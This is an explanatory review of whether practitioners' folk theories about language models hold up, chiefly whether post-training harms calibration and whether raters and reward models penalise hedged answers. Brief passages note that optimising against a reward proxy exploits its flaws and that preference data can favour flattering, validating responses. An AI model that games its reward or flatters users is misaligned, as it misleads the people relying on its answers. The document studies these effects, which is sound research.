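# Do practitioners' folk theories about language models survive testing?

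## What a folk theory of language models is and how to test one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers inside it, called weights. Even engineers who know every step of the training usually cannot tell from the weights why a model gave a particular answer, so people who build and use these systems rely on informal explanations. These include the claims that a model guesses confidently because human raters reward it for doing so, that it sounds most certain where it has the least information, that it only predicts the next word, and that safety training changes it only superficially.

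Explanations like these are folk theories, informal accounts of how a system works that guide how people use it. A developer who thinks a chatbot bluffs may ask it to give its confidence as a percentage with every answer, and one who thinks safety training is superficial may add a separate filter.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation rather than the expertise of the person giving it. A researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same model. Several famous slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text, and the claim that models stitch words together without meaning was only one part of it. "A blurry JPEG of the web" was an analogy with image compression. On Lin's account,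 a phrase like this becomes a folk theory once people stretch it beyond its original scope to explain everything a model does.

Lin describes six misconceptions of this sort, each with something true in it.

| Folk claim | Kernel of truth |
|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | The first stage of training does teach it to predict the next piece of text |
| A model gives the average of the internet | It learns which continuations of a text are probable |
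| A model just memorises its training data | It compresses that data, and sometimes repeats passages word for word |
| A model remembers everything about me, or remembers nothing | Its weights stay fixed during use and its working memory is limited, but a product may store chats separately |
| Fine-tuning and human feedback are a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have outside filters, which operators can switch on or off without retraining |
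| A model thinks like a human, or understands nothing at all | It performs many tasks well without a body or a human-like mind |

Some people dismiss the model as a trivial text machine and others treat it as a person, and claims about memory and understanding err in both directions. The mistake is usually to generalize from one true feature to the whole system. Lin's answer to the claim that a model is "the average of the internet" includes a test in which GPT-4 received search results along with each question. Its factual accuracy rose by 32.6% to 49%, with no change to the model.

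Lin's article is a conceptual analysis with no new data. It can show that a conclusion does not follow from the feature people cite for it, but that does not make the conclusion false. For example, human feedback changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge, but how deeply it changes them has to be measured.

Professionals also rely on ready-made ideas about AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that people used shared frames to keep up with the news, talk to colleagues and family, and decide who is responsible for what AI does. Frames for what an AI system is ranged from a passive tool to a "digital mind".

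*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. The participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what it is like and what users can expect of it. They based these theories on what terms such as "machine learning" suggested to them, their own experience with chatbots and analogies with familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used chatbots. Focus groups can reveal what people believe but are poor at showing how common each belief is. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India by a research centre on news and technology, people lacked a clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and fell back on words like "thinking", which is probably one source of the theories that humanise chatbots.

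*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that studies that draw out folk theories focus more on what the theories reveal about users' perceptions than on whether they are accurate. Testing a folk theory requires first splitting it into separate claims. For example, "Human feedback rewards confident guessing" contains at least three claims: that raters prefer a confident answer to one with hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think", that the scoring system built from their choices also favors confident answers, and that a model trained on those scores guesses more as a result. Each claim concerns a different step in making a model, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

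### How developers train a language model

In the first step, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program looks up which token came next, takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and adjusts the weights to make that number smaller. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

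*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with two models and the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, and Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI, both correctly named George W. Bush. The base model then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline for rules on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar, while Tülu added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

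Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to example prompts. The objective is still to predict the next token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next in the InstructGPT recipe. Raters see different answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually by adapting a copy of the fine-tuned model so that it outputs a single score for each answer. Under the standard rule, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

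P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula has no term for truth. Correct answers earn higher scores only to the extent that raters chose them.

The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

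average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved, and developers choose β to set the size of the penalty for that movement. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers want, and optimising hard against a proxy tends to exploit its flaws. One well-known result is a bias towards longer answers.

Many open models don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A quirk found in reward models therefore may not appear in a model trained with DPO, although a quirk in the raters' choices could appear in both.

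The newest training stage is reinforcement learning with checked answers, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, defines it as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker. On a mathematics problem, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before its final answer. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. The share of computing used for post-training has grown since.

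People often say "RLHF" when they mean all of post-training. That usage is too broad for testing, because a checker that rewards correct answers and a reward model that reflects human preferences may have quite different effects on how confident a model sounds.

### Calibration and discrimination

"How sure" a model is can also mean several things. Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model produces when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right. Sampled confidence is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Researchers can also read the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Assertiveness is how certain the wording sounds to a reader. It can differ from stated confidence, as when a model gives a stated confidence of 60% for an answer whose wording expresses no doubt.

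Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model holds at 70%, 70% are right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the condition as

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

and the usual measure of how far a model falls short of it is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

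ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b, n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If the model then gives thirty more answers at 60% confidence and eighteen are right, the new bin has no gap and holds three quarters of all the answers. The ECE drops to 0.05, even though the model is as overconfident at 90% as before.

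ECE also depends on how answers are binned, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width for its main measure, whereas *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

A model can also have an ECE of zero even though its confidence is useless for identifying its mistakes. Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A attaches 70% confidence to every answer, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which three answers are wrong. Model B attaches 95% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29, which is very bad, yet a user who discards every answer below 90% catches all the errors.

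Unlike Model A, Model B shows discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, whatever its average level. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Model B wins in all 21 possible pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0. Model A ties in all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

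AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it is useful when the values themselves may be unreliable. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, because stated confidence is often on a distorted scale and sampled confidence comes in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples. Papers commonly also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score combines the two properties, so model A (0.21) and model B (about 0.22) get nearly the same score for opposite reasons.

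Real models can look like B. *Know When You're Wrong* examined five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found strong discrimination but high calibration error. So an overconfident model may still have some signal of when it is wrong.

### What each kind of test can show

Most folk theories claim that one thing causes another, and a measurement alone rarely shows whether such a claim is true. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, the questions are whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have altered the result for a particular input. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

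Joshi and colleagues meant the ladder for research on the inner workings of models, but it applies equally well to training experiments. Comparing released models and reading internal activity with probes are on the lowest rung. Training copies of a model that differ in one ingredient, changing the reward, and intervening on internal activity are on the middle rung, and hardly anything reaches the top one.

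Comparing released models is the easiest test but also the weakest. Two companies' chatbots differ in size, data and training recipe. Even a base model and its own chat version have several training stages between them, and developers often keep the data secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how undisclosed data can mislead. If test questions have leaked into a model's earlier training data, reinforcement learning with a meaningless reward can raise its score as much as a real reward does. To address this, the team published the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved states of the model) for a whole family of models. Anyone can now measure the same model before and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. This can trace a change in behavior to one stage, but each stage still combines a method with a dataset.

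Training copies of a model that differ in one ingredient removes that ambiguity. When the ingredient is the reward, the test bears directly on beliefs about what feedback teaches. Finlay and colleagues came close to this design. They started every run from the same checkpoint, used the same learning algorithm, and varied when the model stated its confidence and what the reward compared that confidence with. Differences in calibration between such runs are hard to attribute to the base model. However, this kind of test is expensive, and results from their models, which had 7 and 30 billion parameters, may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

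Testing theories about what goes on inside a model requires other tools, such as probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if a probe can predict from one layer's activity that the model will refuse a request, then that layer contains information about refusal. The model may still not use that information there, since an earlier part of the network could be causing both the activity and the refusal.

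In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. If refusals rise when they push the activity in a certain direction, they have found a way to increase refusals on the prompts they tried. They have not shown that the model needs this direction to refuse, or that the intervention will work on new prompts, but authors often write as if they had. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the methods supported. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

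The belief determines which of the stronger tests counts most. Testing a theory about where a habit comes from requires a training experiment, while testing a theory about its mechanism requires an intervention.

### Four verdicts

A folk theory that has gone through this process gets one of four verdicts.

- It survives if its central claim holds in a test strong enough for that claim, and in more than one family of models.
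- It survives in a narrower form if the claim holds only under conditions that the popular version leaves out, such as one training method or one measure of confidence.
- It fails if a suitable test contradicts a claim that the theory cannot do without.
- It counts as not tested if the only evidence is of a weaker kind than the claim needs, however much of it there is.

The last rule is the strictest. Even if chat models were worse calibrated than their base models in a dozen released pairs, that would not test the belief that RLHF is the cause. Testing it requires varying the RLHF and holding everything else fixed.

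## Does post-training break a model's calibration?

Many practitioners believe that a base model's confidence matches its accuracy and that RLHF ruins this calibration. Measuring base models is enough to check the first claim, but testing the second requires a training experiment.

### Where the belief comes from

The first claim goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse,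 and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

The paper also reports what Kadavath and colleagues call "a quick experiment" on RLHF models that Anthropic had trained from the same base models. Their probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed them. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a number known as the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

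new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

With T = 2.5, the value the researchers used, a probability of 99% for one of two options drops to 86%, and 95% drops to 76%. The same T worked on three different sets of questions. The adjustment never changes the order of the options, so it could not have helped if RLHF had scrambled the model's confidence. RLHF had mostly pushed the probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. The researchers warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

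Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the second claim famous. They compare the probability GPT-4 assigned to its answers with its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The two matched closely before post-training but not after. OpenAI did not disclose the details of the training, so the plots show only that calibration got worse somewhere between two versions of one model. The result soon became so well known that a commenter on *are language models good at making predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could refer to "the de-calibration result from the GPT-4 paper" without explaining it.

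Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, still cite the GPT-4 report to say that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. They checked the technical reports of nine newer releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Beliefs about today's commercial models therefore rest largely on a plot in the 2023 GPT-4 report and on research with smaller open models.

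But two months after the GPT-4 report, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a chat model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its sampled confidence. They tested five chat models and estimated sampled confidence from ten answers to each question, because most companies did not release token probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 for sampled confidence and 0.024 for stated confidence. On science exam questions, the ECE was 0.219 for sampled confidence and 0.201 for stated confidence, but it fell to 0.056 when the prompt asked for four candidate answers with a probability for each.

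Stated confidence was not better calibrated in every test. Claude 1's was worse than its sampled confidence on the science questions, and the improvement in Llama 2's chat model was inconsistent. Because Tian and colleagues compared two measures within each finished model, their main result can't show whether RLHF helped or harmed stated confidence. In a separate comparison, RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities. So a chat model may be badly calibrated on one measure and fairly well calibrated on another.

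### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Pretraining does not explicitly train models to judge their own accuracy, so it is not obvious why base models should be calibrated at all. In the Apple paper *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation. They measure a form of sampled confidence that ignores wording. They ask the model each question 50 times and group answers with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right.

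The explanation starts from the pretraining loss, the negative log probability of the actual text. Suppose that on many questions a model puts 70% on its top answer, which is correct only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one group, the average loss is

−0.6 ln(0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.3) ≈ 0.696

With 60% on the top answer it would be

−0.6 ln(0.6) − 0.4 ln(0.4) ≈ 0.673

The model could therefore reduce its loss without learning any new facts, by moving some probability away from its top answer whenever its confidence is 70%. An underconfident model could similarly reduce its loss by moving probability toward its top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

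The next step is to assume that pretraining makes every reduction in loss that the model can easily learn, so a base model should have no miscalibration that it could easily correct. This assumption has partial theoretical support.

The last step of the argument is to explain what makes a correction easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do that, its internal state must contain an estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris" before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a limited version of this step, showing that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction.

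The theory leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be well calibrated, since a question such as "What is the capital of France?" usually settles the likely answers in advance.
- RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with checked answers can break calibration, because they do not minimise the pretraining loss. The theory does not say that they must.
- Written reasoning can break calibration even in a base model, because on a hard problem the model's final answer is not predictable until it has worked through the steps.

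To test these, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two math datasets (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

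Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Larger models were better calibrated in Anthropic's tests, but those tests used the probabilities that models assigned to lettered answer options.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The paper's abstract attributes this to reinforcement learning, which it says "systematically breaks" calibration. The body of the paper says only that post-training "can" do so, and its one comparison within a single line of models did not involve reinforcement learning. That comparison followed Mistral 7B through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because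 supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss and DPO replaces it. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuning models to answer questions about images improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened.

Base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but writing out their reasoning made them underconfident on the same problems. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times, reaches the correct answer in 30 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other 20. Its most common answer is correct, but its confidence is only 60%, the share of attempts that gave that answer. If this happens on every problem, the model is right 100% of the time at 60% confidence. Post-trained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

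Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. Where the add-on's predictions were more accurate, the model's calibration error was lower, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation from one model family and one dataset.

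### Training copies of the same model in different ways

*Know When You're Wrong* tested the second claim by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different methods, each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option or, for open questions, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

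| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning with checked answers | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error. Reinforcement learning left AUROC unchanged and slightly lowered ECE, which does not support the abstract's claim that both it and DPO "degraded" the reliability of the model's confidence. DPO did make that confidence somewhat worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

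The lower ECE is not much of an improvement either. Accuracy rose while most confidence values stayed near 100%, which automatically narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the least confident tenth of the starting model's answers had an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 55%. The figures were 97% and 60% after reinforcement learning, and they were 61% and 58% after supervised fine-tuning.

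Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found much the same in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on commonsense questions and content moderation, and tested them on these and two further datasets. For the smallest model on the commonsense questions, supervised fine-tuning cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.074, while reinforcement learning with checked answers cut it only to 0.244. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but mainly by raising accuracy, and most predictions kept a confidence close to 100%.

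The comparison of methods is partly confounded, because the fine-tuned models answered immediately while those trained by reinforcement learning reasoned in writing first. After written reasoning, the probability of the final token mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is only weak evidence of whether that answer is right. In one experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was again almost certain.

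Yaldiz and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning did not repair the overconfidence. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models, and in at least 94% of these responses the final answer had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning therefore had hardly any moderately confident responses to reinforce.

Both experiments started from models that were already overconfident, so they could not show reinforcement learning breaking good calibration. It would break calibration if, for example, it took a model with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy and left it with 95% confidence and 75% accuracy. If an overconfident model starts at 95% confidence and stays there, training has failed to repair its calibration, but skipping the reinforcement learning would not have prevented the problem.

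The starting model probably accounts for much of the apparent clash with Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared post-trained models with base models. The Qwen3 models had already gone through reinforcement learning, and their confidence was so close to 100% that calibration had little room to get worse. But the methods also differed. The Mistral comparison used DPO and measured confidence by sampling, whereas the Qwen3 experiments used token probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would make even a well-calibrated model overconfident, but they leave testing this to future work.

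### Why rewarding whole answers pushes confidence up

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for a response with a correct final answer and 0 for any other. The average reward is then the total probability of all correct responses. Take again the questions on which the top answer is right 60% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that a single alternative is right in the other 40%. A model that gives its top answer with probability q earns on average

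0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward keeps rising until q reaches 1, whereas the pretraining loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where confidence equals accuracy. If one answer is right even slightly more often than the other, the best policy under the reward is to give it every time. The argument doesn't depend on human raters, so a checker that never makes a mistake creates the same pressure, unless the reward also scores the model's confidence.

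Ma and colleagues state the general proposition that, without a term that favours variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses is also optimal. The difference hardly matters for sampled confidence, which groups responses with the same answer. Total confidence is justified on training questions that the model has learned to answer correctly, but the model is overconfident on new questions if it stays nearly certain and is right less often.

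The KL penalty from the RLHF formula weakens the pressure. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies an answer's starting odds by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its advantage in average reward. In the example, Δ is 0.2, so a model that starts at 60% would end at 92% if β is 0.1, and at practically 100% if β is 0.001, the setting in *Know When You're Wrong*. Yaldiz and colleagues left out the penalty, as many developers now do. Real training stops well before this optimum, so the calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size.

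Ma and colleagues observed such a change when they trained Qwen3-8B, another model that had already been post-trained, on mathematics problems. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy was much lower, at 27.5% before this training and 42.5% afterwards.

Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.263 (the paper's own summary gives 0.248) because accuracy improved so much. A second measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, this measure cannot exceed ECE, so the researchers must have calculated it differently, which makes the rise in confidence the firmer evidence. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so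 the model's confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

Stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probabilities both before training, when its ECE was 0.435, and afterwards, when it was 0.372. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. The advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence on factual questions in 2023 did not carry over to this model and these mathematics problems.

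### Verdict: it survives in a narrower form

Base models are well calibrated when they choose among lettered options, as measured by token probabilities. They are also well calibrated when they give short, direct answers to factual or mathematical questions, as measured by sampled confidence. This second result holds in four model families, but not for mathematics with written reasoning, where base models are underconfident. The evidence does not cover the confidence that base models state in words.

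Whether post-training harms calibration depends on the method. Supervised fine-tuning mostly preserves calibration and can repair it, at least on multiple-choice and short-answer tasks. DPO was associated with a clear loss of calibration in sampled confidence in the Mistral models, but made little difference to a Qwen3 model that was already overconfident. Reinforcement learning with checked answers largely preserves existing overconfidence in token probabilities, and can increase it in mathematics.

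Comparisons from Anthropic, OpenAI, and Tian and colleagues all suggest that the probabilities models assign to their answers are less well calibrated in RLHF models. None of them varied RLHF while holding the rest of the training fixed, so on this evidence the claim that RLHF is the cause is not tested. Saying that RLHF "ruins" calibration also overstates the damage in the one case where researchers tried to undo it, because a single temperature restored most of the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models.

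## Do raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

The belief that RLHF rewards confidence combines three claims: raters prefer confident answers, reward models learn that preference, and language models trained on the reward models' scores change their wording as a result.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines plain answers ("It's Nouakchott"), emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott").

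### What raters choose

For the first link, Zhou and colleagues coded the wording in four preference datasets: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one synthetic set. Emphatic wording was slightly more common in the answers raters rejected than in those they chose (2.95% against 2.72%), contrary to the researchers' expectation. Hedges were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In pairwise comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

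So these raters had a bias against hedges and none in favour of emphasis. That narrows the belief, but people can take a plain answer as confident too. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings 86% of the time, emphatic ones 89% and hedged ones less than 10%. Even when the reply began "I think it's", they relied on it only 44% of the time. If raters read answers the same way, a plain answer already sounds almost as sure to them as an emphatic one, so emphasis adds little.

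The bias against hedges is small, a difference of about half a percentage point in how often hedges occur, and raters may not be reacting to the hedges at all. Writers hedge more when they know less, so hedged answers may also be worse, and a rater who cared only about quality would still reject them more often. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, which was not possible in this analysis of existing datasets.

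Research has similarly narrowed the related belief that raters prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### What reward models score

Reward models are easier to test than people, because a researcher can score the same answer in many wordings. Zhou and colleagues tested an open model from OpenAssistant, trained on the four datasets above. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common phrases and averaged the scores.

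| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps imply that a plain reply with the average plain score would beat a hedged reply with the average hedged score with probability σ(4.03 + 1.86), or 99.7%. An emphatic reply would beat the hedged one 94% of the time. The raters' own preferences were far weaker, partly because a hedge makes up most of a very short reply like those in the test but only a small part of the longer texts that raters compared. The reward model also scored plain wording far above emphatic wording, so its scores did not simply rise with how certain a reply sounded.

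Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence in numbers instead of words. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that marks one answer in each pair as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. They explained the scale in the prompt.

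The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher. This is reasonable for chosen answers, but they did the same for rejected ones. When the researchers attached high confidence to the rejected answer and low confidence to the chosen one, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. The pattern also appeared in Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can serve as a reward model because DPO training makes its probabilities act as scores.

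This design holds the answer fixed, so the quality of the answer cannot explain the preference. It does not show where the preference came from. Leng and colleagues point out that the datasets used to train reward models rarely contain confidence scores. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned to prefer high scores from raters who compared them. They may have generalised from how raters treated hedges, or the preference may have come from pretraining.

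### Are newer reward models different?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions from four datasets, including GSM8K and MMLU. They wrote each answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can do the task, they argue, should rank the answers in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

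A reward model can therefore acceptably score a correct answer lower for hedging, as long as it still scores that answer above a wrong one. The models tested often failed to do this. Their accuracy, meaning how often they scored the correct answer above a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. On GSM8K, the Skywork model that led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

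One of the five, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost 9.4 points, while the four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6. This comparison makes the older model look better than it should, because its accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems was close to chance even without hedges and so had less room to fall.

Comparing two wrong answers, one hedged and one direct, avoids this problem. The older model preferred the hedged answer in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the dataset. The three newer models from Skywork did so in 1% to 24%. The fourth newer model, from the Allen Institute for AI, ranged from 6% to 63%, so it favoured the hedged answer on one dataset. Otherwise, the newer models penalised hedging at least as heavily as the older model, and usually more.

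Fein and colleagues also found a simple correction. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but mostly scored hedged wording higher where they had ranked them incorrectly. So the models already had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, which the general penalty had masked.

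### What the trained model writes

Fein and colleagues did not train any assistants with their corrected models, so their results don't cover the third link. Zhou and colleagues examined that link by comparing released models at different stages of training. They used base, supervised fine-tuned and RLHF models from the GPT-3 family, and base and chat models from the Llama 2 family. They asked each model multiple-choice questions, and most prompts invited it to express how certain it was. The models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF, and the reverse was true afterwards.

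In a larger test of nine released models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, 20% of answers contained emphatic wording and 14% contained hedges. The most common emphatic phrase, "I am confident", occurred 4,585 times in about 125,000 answers, and the most common hedge, "I'm not sure", occurred 2,338 times. But the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Anthropic's model, hedged more often than they used emphatic wording.

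RLHF models became emphatic even though neither the raters nor the reward model preferred emphasis to plain wording. This is probably because the prompts made the models say how certain they were, which left them to choose mostly between emphasis and hedging, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored emphasis well above hedging. However, OpenAI and Meta used other reward models, which may have scored these phrases differently.

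These comparisons cover only finished models, and the Llama 2 comparison also combines supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. A model can learn a habit from example answers as well as from preferences. For flattery, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than supervised fine-tuning data.

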